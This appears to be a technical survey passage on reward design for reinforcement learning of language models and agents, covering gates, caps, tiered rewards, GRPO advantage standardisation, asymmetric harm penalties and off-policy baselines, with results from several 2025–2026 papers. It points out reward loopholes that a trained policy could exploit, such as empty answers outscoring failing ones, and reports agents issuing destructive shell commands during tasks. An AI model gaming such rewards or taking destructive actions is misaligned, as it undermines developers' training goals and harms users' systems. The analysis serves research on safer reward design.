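Some gates only reduce the reward. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small programs, called tools, and a description of how to call each one. A judge gave every tool a score between 0 and 1. If the tool's name or inputs differed between the description and the code, the training program halved the score.

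If the judge gives 0.4 to a tool that doesn't match its description, the tool still earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, although a model that followed the description might be unable to call it. If good code raises the score to 0.9, the mismatched tool earns 0.45, more than a consistent tool with a score of 0.4. Halving guarantees the right order only if the judge's scores for all tools are within a factor of two of one another. Multiplying by zero instead would keep mismatched tools from earning any reward.

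Tam and colleagues reduced the damage by treating the judge's score as a separate reward. A mismatched tool also loses a format reward of 0.5, and a third reward depends on how many of 16 new questions a model answers correctly by calling the tool. But code with a syntax error gets −0.5 from the judge, while an answer with no code gets 0 on every reward, so a model that can't write valid code gets a better judge's score by writing none.

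### Caps

A cap limits the total reward after a severe failure, however good the rest of the answer is. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes a reward for following instructions that uses both penalties and caps. The reward starts as the share of the prompt's constraints that the answer meets. The training program then subtracts up to 0.4 for repetition, 0.3 for being too short, 0.2 for using the wrong script and 0.1 for being too long. Finally it applies the lowest cap that fits:

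| Failure | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Degenerate repetition | −0.5 |
| Answer cut off at the length limit | −0.25 |
| Substantial use of the wrong script | 0 |
| All constraints met, but far too short | 0.2 |

The caps are necessary because the penalties are small. Without a cap, an answer that meets every constraint but repeats one sentence endlessly would get 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, more than the 0.4 for a fluent answer that meets two of five constraints. With the cap it gets −0.5, so the developer doesn't need to calculate a penalty large enough to outweigh every possible merit.

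The weak point is again the empty answer, which scores 0, higher than an answer that loops or runs out of space. If 15 answers in a group of 16 loop and the last is empty, the empty one scores 0.47 above the group's mean, so training makes it more probable. This may rarely have mattered, because an earlier training stage had already reduced looping in the largest model to 1.9% of its outputs. Scoring empty answers at or below the lowest cap would remove the problem.

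Reinforcement learning raised the six models' scores for following Arabic instructions by 7 points on average. On one benchmark, the largest model met every constraint for 83.7% of prompts before this training and for between 94% and 95% afterward. The training used that benchmark's checking programs but different prompts. The improvement reflects the whole reward, not just the caps.

### Tiered sums

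When a prompt has several constraints, partial credit can give a higher average score to an answer that fully meets fewer of them. Suppose there are four constraints. Answer A meets two and scores 0.9 on each of the others. Answer B meets three and scores 0.1 on the last. The average is 0.95 for A and 0.775 for B.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, avoid this by counting the constraints that an answer meets and adding only the *average* partial score of those it fails:

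reward = (number met + average partial score of the failed ones) / number of constraints

Answer A now gets (2 + 0.9)/4 = 0.725, and B still gets 0.775. A failed constraint always has a partial score below 1, so all the partial credit together is worth less than meeting one more constraint. The partial score is exp(−3v), where v is the size of the violation relative to the permitted range.

Wen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the same data with different rewards. The first two columns of results show how often answers on their own test set met every constraint, and the last two show averages that also include three public benchmarks.

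| Reward | 4B, all met | 8B, all met | 4B, average | 8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all constraints met, otherwise 0 | 10.5% | 14.2% | 47.3% | 49.4% |
| Share of constraints met | 12.8% | 17.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Plain average of graded scores | 14.1% | 16.0% | 51.6% | 53.5% |
| Tiered sum | 15.3% | 19.6% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Rewarding the larger model with the plain average of graded scores produced fewer fully compliant answers than rewarding it with the number of constraints met, as one would expect if training converged on answers that narrowly missed several constraints. The tiers reversed this drop in full compliance.

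The method treats all constraints as equally important, so meeting a trivial formatting rule outweighs any improvement on a failed safety rule. A developer with one vital requirement would need to give it its own higher tier.

### Forcing violations below the group's average

Under GRPO, a violating answer can still have a positive advantage if its task reward is high enough. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, calculate a new penalty for every group to prevent this. If n answers have rewards r₁ to rₙ, and k of them violate a constraint, the program subtracts δ from each violating answer's reward, where

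δ ≥ (n · highest violating reward + n · γ − sum of all rewards) / (n − k)

Here γ is a chosen margin. The bound on δ comes from requiring the best violating answer to end up at least γ below the group's new mean.

In the researchers' example, three pieces of creative writing have rewards of 8, 8 and 3, and the second violates a constraint. With γ = 1, δ = (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The rewards become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so only the first piece gets a positive advantage. But the third piece, which is dull but complies, has an advantage of −0.93, lower than the violating piece's −0.46. The method guarantees that a violation has a negative advantage, but not that a compliant piece scores higher than a violating one.

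The penalty also depends on the rest of the group, not on how serious the violation is. The constraint check returns only a pass or a fail, because Liao and colleagues consider partly compliant writing to be as useless as failed writing.

Liao and colleagues compared the group penalty with a simple average of the writing score and the check, using a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The group penalty gave a writing quality of 7.93 and an accuracy of 86.7% on a test of checkable instructions, compared with 7.13 and 84.0% for the average. They also discarded groups from which the model could learn little. Without this filter, writing quality was 7.34 and instruction accuracy was 87.1%, so the filter accounts for most of the improvement in writing and none of the improvement in following instructions.

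Human experts preferred the method to the simple average in 33.5% of comparisons and to training on the writing score alone in 45.5%, with ties allowed. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

### The sign trap

Multiplying by a factor below one reduces a positive reward but raises a negative one. Suppose a piece of advice has a grade of 4 and s = −2. With b = 5, its total is 4 − 10 = −6. If the training program halves the total whenever advice is too long, making this advice too long raises its reward to −3. A gate that sets the total to zero would raise the reward by 6. The asymmetric rule often produces negative totals, so a developer who applies a multiplicative gate to them can end up rewarding the policy for failing the check.

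Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Their method multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the most serious current violation, up to 0.25 for soft constraints and 1 for hard ones. Robot designers usually subtract penalties for power use and jerky movement from the reward, and the factor shrinks those penalties along with the rest of the reward. A robot that exceeds its torque limit also tends to use more power, so the power penalty is reduced just when power use is high, and it disappears entirely when δ = 1.

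Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues write that such a robot benefits from the violation both through the task and through the smaller penalty. The penalty does shrink, but the violation raises the total reward only if that total is negative. With δ = 0.25, a reward of 5 − 2 = 3 falls to 2.25, while a reward of 1 − 3 = −2 rises to −1.5. The factor also carries over to all later steps, so a robot that expects negative rewards can gain by violating a constraint early.

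One remedy is to make every reward term non-negative. Instead of a penalty proportional to its power use ψ, the robot gets a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as power use rises. Because every term is non-negative, multiplying the total by a factor between 0 and 1 can never raise it. The trained robot spent as little as a tenth as much time violating soft constraints as an unconstrained one, but that comparison tests the whole system, not this change alone.

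With the exponential remedy, the policy gains very little by reducing an extreme violation of a constraint to a severe one, because the exponential is 0.007 at ψ = 5μ and almost zero at 10μ. To keep the full penalty, the developer can instead apply the gate only to the task reward and subtract the penalty afterwards, or use a cap, which never raises a reward because it takes the smaller of two numbers.

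### When every answer fails

If every answer in a group fails a gate that returns zero, the policy learns nothing from that group, because all the rewards are equal. If a policy meets a requirement 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will fail 66% of the time. If it meets the requirement 1% of the time, this rises to 92%. The policy therefore learns least from the prompts on which it most often violates the requirement.

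Liao and colleagues discard such groups and draw new prompts. Two of the three training methods Xu and colleagues propose can also skip a prompt when no answer passes, although one first tries to use an answer collected in advance. Discarding a group keeps the policy from learning from a meaningless comparison, but leaves the difficult prompts unlearned.

The asymmetric rule still ranks violations. If eight pieces of advice have constraint scores from −1 to −8 and equal grades, the one at −1 gets the highest reward, and training makes it more likely. Liao and colleagues designed their method to avoid rewarding violations in this way, although a smaller violation may be the first step towards compliance.

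Wen and colleagues' results support ranking failed answers rather than giving them all the same reward. Training with the all-or-nothing reward produced the fewest fully compliant answers at both model sizes, even though it rewarded only full compliance. It also gave pairs of answers in the same group identical rewards much more often than the graded reward did. Nearly compliant answers may be useful in training even when they are useless to the person who asked for them.

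A developer can combine a gate with a graded penalty:

reward = r, if s is zero or more

reward = b·s, if s is negative

With grades from 0 to 10 and b = 5, the four pieces of advice in the earlier table get scores of 5, −1, −15 and −15. Every compliant answer scores higher than every violating one, more harm always brings a larger penalty, and no factor multiplies a negative number. The rule still has the gate's sudden drop at zero, so a small measurement error can make a good answer lose its entire grade.

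## How unequal penalties reach the gradient

A developer writes a and b into the reward, but GRPO updates the policy using advantages, which it computes by standardising the rewards within each group. This step removes b completely in some groups, and where b still has an effect, it is not always the effect of a heavier penalty.

### Penalties that cancel

Suppose the only reward is a penalty c for violating the requirement, and two answers in a group of eight violate it. The rewards are −c twice and 0 six times, so their mean is −0.25c and their standard deviation is about 0.433c. Each violating answer gets an advantage of −0.75c/0.433c = −1.73, and each compliant answer gets +0.58. Since c cancels, penalties of 1 and 1,000 produce the same update.

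The advantages depend instead on how many answers violate the requirement. If one answer in a group of eight violates it, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. If seven violate it, each gets −0.38 and the one compliant answer gets +2.65. GRPO therefore discourages each violation most strongly when violations are rare, and mostly reinforces the few compliant answers when violations are common.

The penalty rate also cancels if all eight answers violate the requirement by different amounts and there is no other reward. Every reward is then b·s, so the standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean are both proportional to b. The least harmful answer gets the same positive advantage at b = 1 as at b = 50.

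Standardisation removes c but leaves the KL term in the loss unchanged, so the earlier relationship between the penalty and the violation rate no longer holds. If the penalty is the only reward, raising c does not reduce violations, and a developer who wants fewer of them would have to lower β.

### When the size of the penalty matters

The ratio of b to a still affects the advantages when a group contains both compliant and violating answers and their scores vary. The table shows the advantages for four pieces of advice with no task reward and a = 1.

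| Constraint score | b = 1 | b = 5 | b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.04 | +0.77 | +0.68 |
| +1 | +0.60 | +0.66 | +0.67 |
| −0.5 | −0.05 | +0.27 | +0.36 |
| −4 | −1.59 | −1.70 | −1.72 |

Raising b from 1 to 5 turns the mildly harmful advice's advantage from negative to positive, because the severe violation pulls the group's mean reward below that of the mildly harmful advice. The update then raises the probability of the mildly harmful advice. It raises the probability of both compliant answers more, so the policy may still become compliant in the long run, but a developer who raised b to discourage mild harm has encouraged it in this group. The group-specific penalty of Liao and colleagues would prevent the change of sign. Raising b from 5 to 50 has little effect because the advantages are already close to what they would be if only the shortfalls counted.

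The size of the penalty also matters when there is a task reward. Suppose three compliant answers are graded 6, three are graded 8, and two violating answers are graded 9. Without a penalty, their advantages are −1.22, +0.41 and +1.22. A penalty of 4 changes them to −0.41, +1.22 and −1.22, so the update now favours the good compliant answers. A penalty of 40 changes them to +0.52, +0.64 and −1.73. The push against violations is only about 40% stronger than with a penalty of 4, while the gap between good and mediocre compliant answers shrinks from 1.63 to 0.12. The main effect of making the penalty very heavy is therefore to hide differences in task reward between compliant answers, but only in groups that contain a violation.

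Some developers subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the example with two violations, the advantages are then −0.75c and +0.25c, so they grow with the penalty, and groups with large penalties dominate the batch's combined update. But increasing every reward in training by the same factor can still have little effect, because common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

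### Standardising each reward separately

A developer can avoid some of these problems by standardising the task reward and the constraint score separately, then adding the results. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the usual order, which is to add first and then standardise. Its method, Constrained GRPO, gives each constraint an adaptive multiplier and scores each answer 1 if it violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The multipliers and the weight of the task reward always sum to one.

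If the program adds the weighted rewards first and then standardises the sum, each component's effective weight is

λₖ · σₖ / σ_sum

where λₖ is the weight the developer or the training program chose, σₖ is the component's standard deviation within the group, and σ_sum is the standard deviation of the combined reward. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 2 and two of eight answers violate the constraint. With equal chosen weights, the grade's effective weight is 4.6 times the constraint's. If only one answer violates it, the factor rises to 6. Standardising each component first makes the effective weights equal to the chosen ones.

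Girgis and colleagues attribute much of the distortion to σ_sum, which changes whenever any multiplier changes. They argue that raising one constraint's multiplier therefore alters the relative weights of the task reward and the other constraints. This can't happen within a single group, because σ_sum divides every component equally and preserves their ratios. The distortion within a group comes from the separate σₖ. A change in σ_sum does affect how much the whole group contributes compared with other groups, which can alter the direction of the combined update.

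The first test of the two orders used a small simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each type of violation. When the program combined the rewards first, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training, although the multipliers stayed small. When it standardised them first, the agent used the permitted violations, and results varied less across five random seeds. With fixed weights and the usual order, even a lava weight of 0.01 brought visits to lava close to their minimum. The cancellation described above would explain this. If all the attempts in a group reach the goal, they differ only in how much lava they touched, so standardisation removes the weight of 0.01.

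The researchers also trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan driving routes. On a difficult set of real scenes, the starting model had an overall driving score of 0.651 out of 1. Constrained GRPO raised it to 0.743 when it combined the rewards first and to 0.774 when it standardised them first. On synthetic scenes that began from a disturbed position, the two versions scored 0.436 and 0.516. Both missed the target of staying on the drivable area in 99% of cases, reaching 88.7% and 92.8% on the real scenes. Training the starting model directly on the overall score, which drops to zero after any serious violation, lowered its score on the real scenes to 0.612.

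The third test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main reward favoured short answers, and correctness was one of three constraints. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
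| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| PPO with adaptive multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, also standardises each reward within the group before adding them. This can preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group contains two answers. Standardising the total gives them advantages of +1 and −1 whether the better one passes one more check than the other or two more. Standardising each check first gives ±1 for one extra check and ±2 for two. Since both GDPO and the better version of Constrained GRPO standardise before adding, that order can't explain the gap between them. The adaptive weights are the more likely cause. At 7 billion parameters, the more accurate model also wrote longer answers, averaging 257 tokens against GDPO's 127, so the methods partly differ in how much correctness they gave up for brevity.

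For the asymmetric rule, separate standardisation preserves the ratio of b to a but removes their overall scale. The developer then uses a weight, applied after standardisation, to set the trade-off between task reward and compliance. However, a tiny penalty can still have the same effect as a large one. If seven answers have s = 0 and the eighth has s = −0.01, the eighth gets a constraint advantage of −2.65, as it would with s = −9.

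### Pushing up and pushing down

Pushing one answer down has a different effect from pushing another up. A language model computes a number called a *logit* for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the policy samples A and gets an advantage of −1, a policy-gradient step of size 1 lowers A's logit by 0.4 and raises B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.1, amounts equal to their probabilities. The new probabilities are about 44%, 44% and 12%. If the policy instead samples B and gets an advantage of +1, the probabilities become about 32%, 59% and 9%.

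Lowering A's probability spreads the lost probability over all the alternatives, and the more probable ones gain most, regardless of whether they are good. If A and B both lead to harmful advice, only C is harmless, and B is more probable than C, penalising A mostly makes B more likely. Raising B's probability takes some from C, even if C would have been just as good.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested rewards and penalties separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version learned only from its correct answers and another only from its wrong ones. They also trained a version on both, multiplying the reward for correct answers by 0.1, which is the asymmetric rule with b ten times a. The table gives the share of test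 problems that each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Training signal | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, correct answers at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Learning only from mistakes raised the single-attempt score almost as much as GRPO did, without reducing the range of problems the model could eventually solve. Learning only from correct answers made the model's output much less varied. On AIME 2025, a harder competition with only 30 problems, the ten-to-one mixture solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and GRPO solved 50.0%, a difference of two problems.

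If P is the probability of a correct answer, rewarding correct answers maximises P and penalising wrong ones minimises 1 − P, so the exact gradients of the two one-sided objectives are identical. The results must therefore differ because of how training approximates those gradients. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem and made several updates from each batch. When all eight answers are correct, positive-only training still makes those particular answers more likely and other correct ones less likely, whereas negative-only training makes no update.

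Ordinary GRPO would have erased all of these differences in weight. Rewards of +0.1 and −1 give the same standardised advantages as +1 and −1, and a batch in which every reward is −1 gives advantages of zero. The researchers therefore turned off advantage normalisation in the one-sided runs.

Negative-only training also got worse after hundreds of updates, while the ten-to-one mixture did not, so some positive reinforcement may be necessary in long runs. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. Making wrong answers less likely helps only if the model's remaining probable answers are better. A model that seldom gives harmless advice would need stronger positive reinforcement for giving it.

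### Learning from an older policy's answers

Training is *off-policy* when the answers in a batch come from a different policy, often an older copy of the one being trained. This happens whenever a developer reuses answers for many updates to save computation. The baseline then stops being a harmless way to reduce noise. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can determine which policy the training reaches. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and their version of it maximises

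average, over the older policy's answers, of (r(y) − V) · log π(y)

A low baseline V puts more weight on pushing up successes, and a high one puts more weight on pushing down failures. Let μ(y) be the older policy's probability of an answer and V_μ the average reward of its answers. If the policy has a separate logit for each whole answer, each update changes the logit of y in proportion to

μ(y) · (r(y) − V) − (V_μ − V) · π(y)

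When V is below V_μ, the second term pushes an answer's probability down more strongly as that probability rises, so the policy ends up spreading probability over several answers. When V equals V_μ, the second term vanishes, and the answer with the largest first term gains probability until it has nearly all of it.

For example, suppose an older policy gives a wrong answer with reward 0 half the time, and two correct answers with reward 1 for 30% and 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.5. Training to convergence on its answers produces these policies:

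| Baseline V | Wrong answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second correct answer is as good as the first and disappears only because the older policy gave it less often. Losing it does no harm when there is only one problem, but a language model uses the same parameters for many problems, and Arnal and colleagues expected the loss of variety to hurt its performance on others. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics with rewards of +1 and −1, replacing the older policy every 250 updates. All seven runs with the baseline at the group's mean eventually collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable, and they suggest this as a default.

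The advantage in these runs was the reward minus the baseline, without division by the standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are correct, the correction changes the advantages from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. If every answer is wrong, each gets +0.1, so the update makes all the wrong answers slightly more probable. This happens because lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that imitates the older policy's answers, good or bad, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same decomposition and interprets the term as a form of caution, since it keeps the policy close to answers for which there is data.

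A developer might instead multiply negative advantages by a factor below one. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes that with two possible rewards this is closely related to lowering the baseline. But scaling leaves a zero advantage unchanged, so a group of equally wrong answers still produces no update. The sign of the baseline shift is easy to confuse. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) presents Arnal and colleagues' method as a way to emphasise failures and reports a recommended shift of +0.01, but their own text recommends −0.1, which emphasises successes.

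#### Reducing the push on answers the policy no longer gives

Off-policy penalties can be destructive because the older policy keeps supplying bad answers after the current policy has stopped giving them. The term −log π(y) has no upper limit, so an update can keep lowering the probability of such an answer forever and damage the model in the process. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, keep correct answers at full weight but multiply the update for each wrong answer by

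min(π(y)/μ(y), 1)

The penalty for a wrong answer weakens as the policy gives that answer less often. If the older policy gave it 10% of the time and the current policy gives it 1% of the time, the penalty has a tenth of its original effect.

The researchers tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, using 16 solutions the model had written for each problem before training. Ordinary REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its answers were unusable. The tapered method kept improving the model. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than the tapered method, so the wrong solutions contained useful information, and the taper let the model learn from it without training becoming unstable.

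Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline to change the balance between successes and failures. Accuracy was highest when correct solutions carried only about 10% to 20% of the total weight. If half the solutions are correct, each failure must be weighted four to nine times as heavily as each success to reach that balance. If only 10% are correct, equal weights already achieve it. No single ratio of b to a would therefore be right for both datasets. The researchers also used the dataset's composition to shift the balance, keeping just one correct solution to each problem and filling the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Over several rounds of training, accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they drew solutions at random.

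This appears to contradict Arnal and colleagues, who advise giving successes slightly more weight. The taper probably explains the difference. It lets the developer weight failures heavily while the policy still makes those mistakes. Without the taper, a heavy penalty keeps acting on answers the current policy rarely gives, so it is safest to reduce the weight of all failures. Both studies used mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, so neither tested a graded constraint score alongside a task reward.

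### Rewards, advantages and KL penalties

A developer can apply unequal rates to the advantages instead of the rewards, but the rate then changes at the group's average score instead of at s = 0. That average moves, like the reference point for unequal learning rates. Suppose all eight pieces of advice in a group help the frozen model, four with s = +1 and four with s = +3. The asymmetric rule never uses b, and GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. Doubling the negative advantages gives the advice with s = +1 an advantage of −2, although it meets the requirement. If the scores are −3 and −1 instead, the advice with s = −1 gets an advantage of +1, so the heavier rate doesn't apply to it even though it is harmful.

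Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, used unequal rates on advantages to train models to follow instructions with up to six constraints. The reward is the share of constraints that an answer meets. For an advantage v, they compute

λ₊ · tanh(kv), if v is zero or more

λ₋ · tanh(kv), if v is negative

with λ₋ greater than λ₊. The function tanh is S-shaped and stays between −1 and +1, so no update can exceed these two limits. This helps when the rewards in a group are almost equal and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns a trivial difference into a large advantage.

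To restore a fixed zero, the method also calculates a second advantage from the reward alone:

2 · √C · (r − 0.5)

where C is the number of constraints in the prompt. If all eight answers meet one of four constraints, their ordinary advantages are all zero, but the second advantage is −1 for each. The method bends both advantages with the formula above and takes a weighted average. The update then pushes all eight answers down and moves probability to answers the policy didn't sample, though these aren't necessarily better.

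Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that a baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the individual answer. This supports subtracting 0.5 but not using the bent function, whose slope depends on the answer's own reward. With graded rewards, the bend can change which policy is best, as the asymmetric rule does.

The method's optional third asymmetry is a larger KL weight for answers with negative advantages than for the rest. The researchers intend this to let the policy move freely when it is improving and to hold it back when it is getting worse. However, a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, which may have given the bad answer more often than the current policy does. With the KL estimate that GRPO normally uses, a token that has become ten times rarer than in the reference model receives an upward pull of 9β. At β = 0.1 this is 0.9, almost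 enough to offset an advantage of −1. A larger KL weight on violations can therefore preserve the answers that the developer is trying to remove. It helps to suppress them only when the policy gives them more often than the reference model did.

The full method improved strict compliance by up to 5.0% over standard GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B. It also samples answers at several temperatures, so that figure doesn't measure the benefit of the unequal rates alone.

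## Training runs that punished harm more than they rewarded help

Four recent systems come close to the asymmetric rule. Each has a separate penalty for some kind of harm, and each improved on its starting model in at least one respect. None of the four papers reports a comparison of unequal rates with equal ones. Much of the evidence about the asymmetry itself therefore has to come from the reward formulas.

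### A do-no-harm penalty for a guide

The closest match is ExecTune, the guide that Lingam and colleagues trained for a frozen Claude model. For strategies in the required format, its reward is the asymmetric rule with a = 1 and b = 1 + κ, as shown earlier. The full reward also has a factor I for the format:

I · (R + c + γJ − κ · max(0, −ΔR))

I is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if Claude solves the problem with the strategy and 0 otherwise, c is a small bonus for the format, J is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and ΔR is the change in reward that the strategy causes.

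The sign trap described earlier can arise from the factor I. Suppose c = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and κ = 4, and Claude would have solved the problem alone. A strategy that the judge scores at 0.8 earns 1.5 if Claude still succeeds and −3.5 if Claude now fails. A strategy in the wrong format earns 0, so training would favour it over a well-formatted strategy that does harm.

Before reinforcement learning, a stronger model proposed strategies, and the researchers trained the guide, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate the ones that worked for the target model. They then trained the guide with GRPO, using eight strategies per problem. The target model, which stayed frozen, was Claude 3.5 Haiku for school mathematics (GSM8K) and Claude 3 Haiku for the two programming tests.

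| Set-up | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 70.9% | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| With an untrained guide | 73.5% | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| With a guide trained only by imitation | 81.1% | 76.7% | 84.2% |
| With a guide trained by Asawa and colleagues' method | 84.6% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| With the ExecTune guide | 93.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.9% | 83.3% | 84.2% |

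These gains are large, but the results don't show whether the do-no-harm term contributed to them. The reinforcement learning stage introduced the task reward, the format rule, the judge and the penalty together, and Lingam and colleagues report no run without the penalty. They also don't report the value of κ or how often a strategy turned a right answer into a wrong one. Their step-by-step summary specifies a reward with only R, c and the format rule, so the penalty may not have been active in the runs behind the table.

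The size of κ may also matter less than the formula suggests. If Claude always solves a problem alone, ΔR can only be 0 or −1, and if Claude always fails, ΔR can only be 0 or +1. In either case, no group of strategies contains both help and harm. When the judge gives every strategy in such a group the same score, the group has only two different rewards, and GRPO's standardisation removes the size of the gap between them. κ can still affect how much harm counts relative to the judge's score. It also matters on problems that Claude solves some of the time, if the training program runs Claude several times per strategy to get a graded ΔR.

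### Hints for three models at once

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* trained a hint generator on how its hints affected three frozen models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano. Each hint went to all three models, and the reward was the average of three scores.

| Effect of the hint on a model's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer becomes right | +1 |
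| Right answer stays right | 0 |
| Wrong answer stays wrong | −0.5 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | −1 |

The researchers write that giving −1 whenever the final answer is wrong, the obvious alternative, made the hints over-assertive. On their account, almost every hint fails on a hard question, and the few that work tend to be assertive. The generator therefore becomes more assertive on easier questions too, where this turns right answers into wrong ones. They picked −0.5 in a small sweep on validation questions and report, without giving the numbers, that harm rates were similar for nearby values.

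These scores still count help more than harm, even though they seem to put harm first. A hint that changes nothing already gets −0.5 on a question that the model had wrong. Compared with changing nothing, correcting an answer gains 1.5 and spoiling one loses 1, so a = 1.5 and b = 1 in the asymmetric rule. Equal penalties would have given 2 and 1, so the researchers did move the reward towards caution.

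The researchers' account of the cause is probably incomplete. If every hint in a group fails on every model, all the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update, whether an unrepaired error scores −1 or −0.5. If all three models were wrong at first, the reward rises in equal steps with the number of corrected answers, and standardisation removes the effect of their size. If all three were right at first, that score never applies. The choice between −1 and −0.5 can therefore matter only on questions that some models got right and others got wrong.

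Such questions were common. For any two of the models, only about a third of the questions that either got wrong were questions that both got wrong. Suppose one model was wrong at first and two were right:

| Effect of the hint | Reward with −0.5 | Reward with −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Corrects one answer, spoils none | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Corrects one answer, spoils one | 0 | 0 |
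| Corrects one answer, spoils two | −0.33 | −0.33 |

When spoiled answers and unrepaired errors carry equal penalties, a hint that corrects one answer and spoils two scores the same as a hint that changes nothing. This tie can lead more directly to over-assertive hints, and scoring unrepaired errors at −0.5 removes it. Even then, a hint that corrects one answer and spoils another scores higher than one that changes nothing, although the number of right answers stays the same. Scoring unrepaired errors at 0 would make those two hints tie, and a penalty of more than 1 for spoiling an answer would then put the hint that changes nothing ahead.

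On 1,145 test questions, adding reinforcement learning to imitation lowered the share of right answers that the hints spoiled from 8.0% to 6.0% for Claude (18 fewer answers), from 4.1% to 3.5% for Gemini (6 fewer) and from 4.4% to 4.0% for GPT-5 Nano (3 fewer). The two smaller changes are well within the margin of error. For GPT-5 Nano, nine of the twelve additional right answers came from correcting wrong answers. This comparison doesn't test the unequal scores, because the imitation stage used no reward.

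The mix of training questions may have mattered more than the scores. All three models already answered about 71% of the questions correctly. For reinforcement learning, the researchers tried shares of these already-correct questions from 30% to 70% and settled on 50%. A hint on such a question can only do harm or have no effect, so their share determines how much of the training is about leaving right answers alone.

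Harm also varied widely on three new sets of image questions, where the hints spoiled between 1% and 16% of right answers, depending on the model and the set. The researchers read 40 spoiled cases from their tests and found that the most common fault was a hint that pointed to a prominent but irrelevant object. In the next most common pattern, the hint pointed to the right evidence but the model still changed its answer. A penalty on the hint generator can do little to prevent that second pattern.

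### Penalties on harmful steps

An agent can do harm during a multi-step task and still finish it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the ordinary outcome reward and adds a program that checks every action against fixed rules. The program subtracts λ when an action breaks a rule and adds a credit when the agent completes a required step, such as checking a precondition. It applies each penalty to the tokens of the offending action rather than to the whole attempt. The training program standardises the outcome rewards and the step rewards separately before combining them.

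The most realistic test was TerminalBench, where the agent types commands into a real shell. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete a database. The table gives averages over five seeds for Qwen3-4B.

| | Outcome reward only | With step penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

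Violations fell almost sixfold overall and about eighteenfold per productive action, so the agent did not reduce them by doing less. Li and Shi describe task success as equal because the 2.5-point difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. But the agent fails about nine tasks in ten and has little success to lose, so the test can't show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent.

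The researchers also built simpler simulated tasks, in system administration and customer service, that the agent could learn to solve. On these tasks, the agent trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every attempt, while the full method almost eliminated violations and kept success high. The researchers chose rules that don't determine whether the task succeeds, such as reading a file before changing it. Following these rules takes away little task reward, so the Lagrange multiplier is close to zero and even a small penalty should be enough. These tasks are therefore poorly suited to testing whether unequal rates have an advantage.

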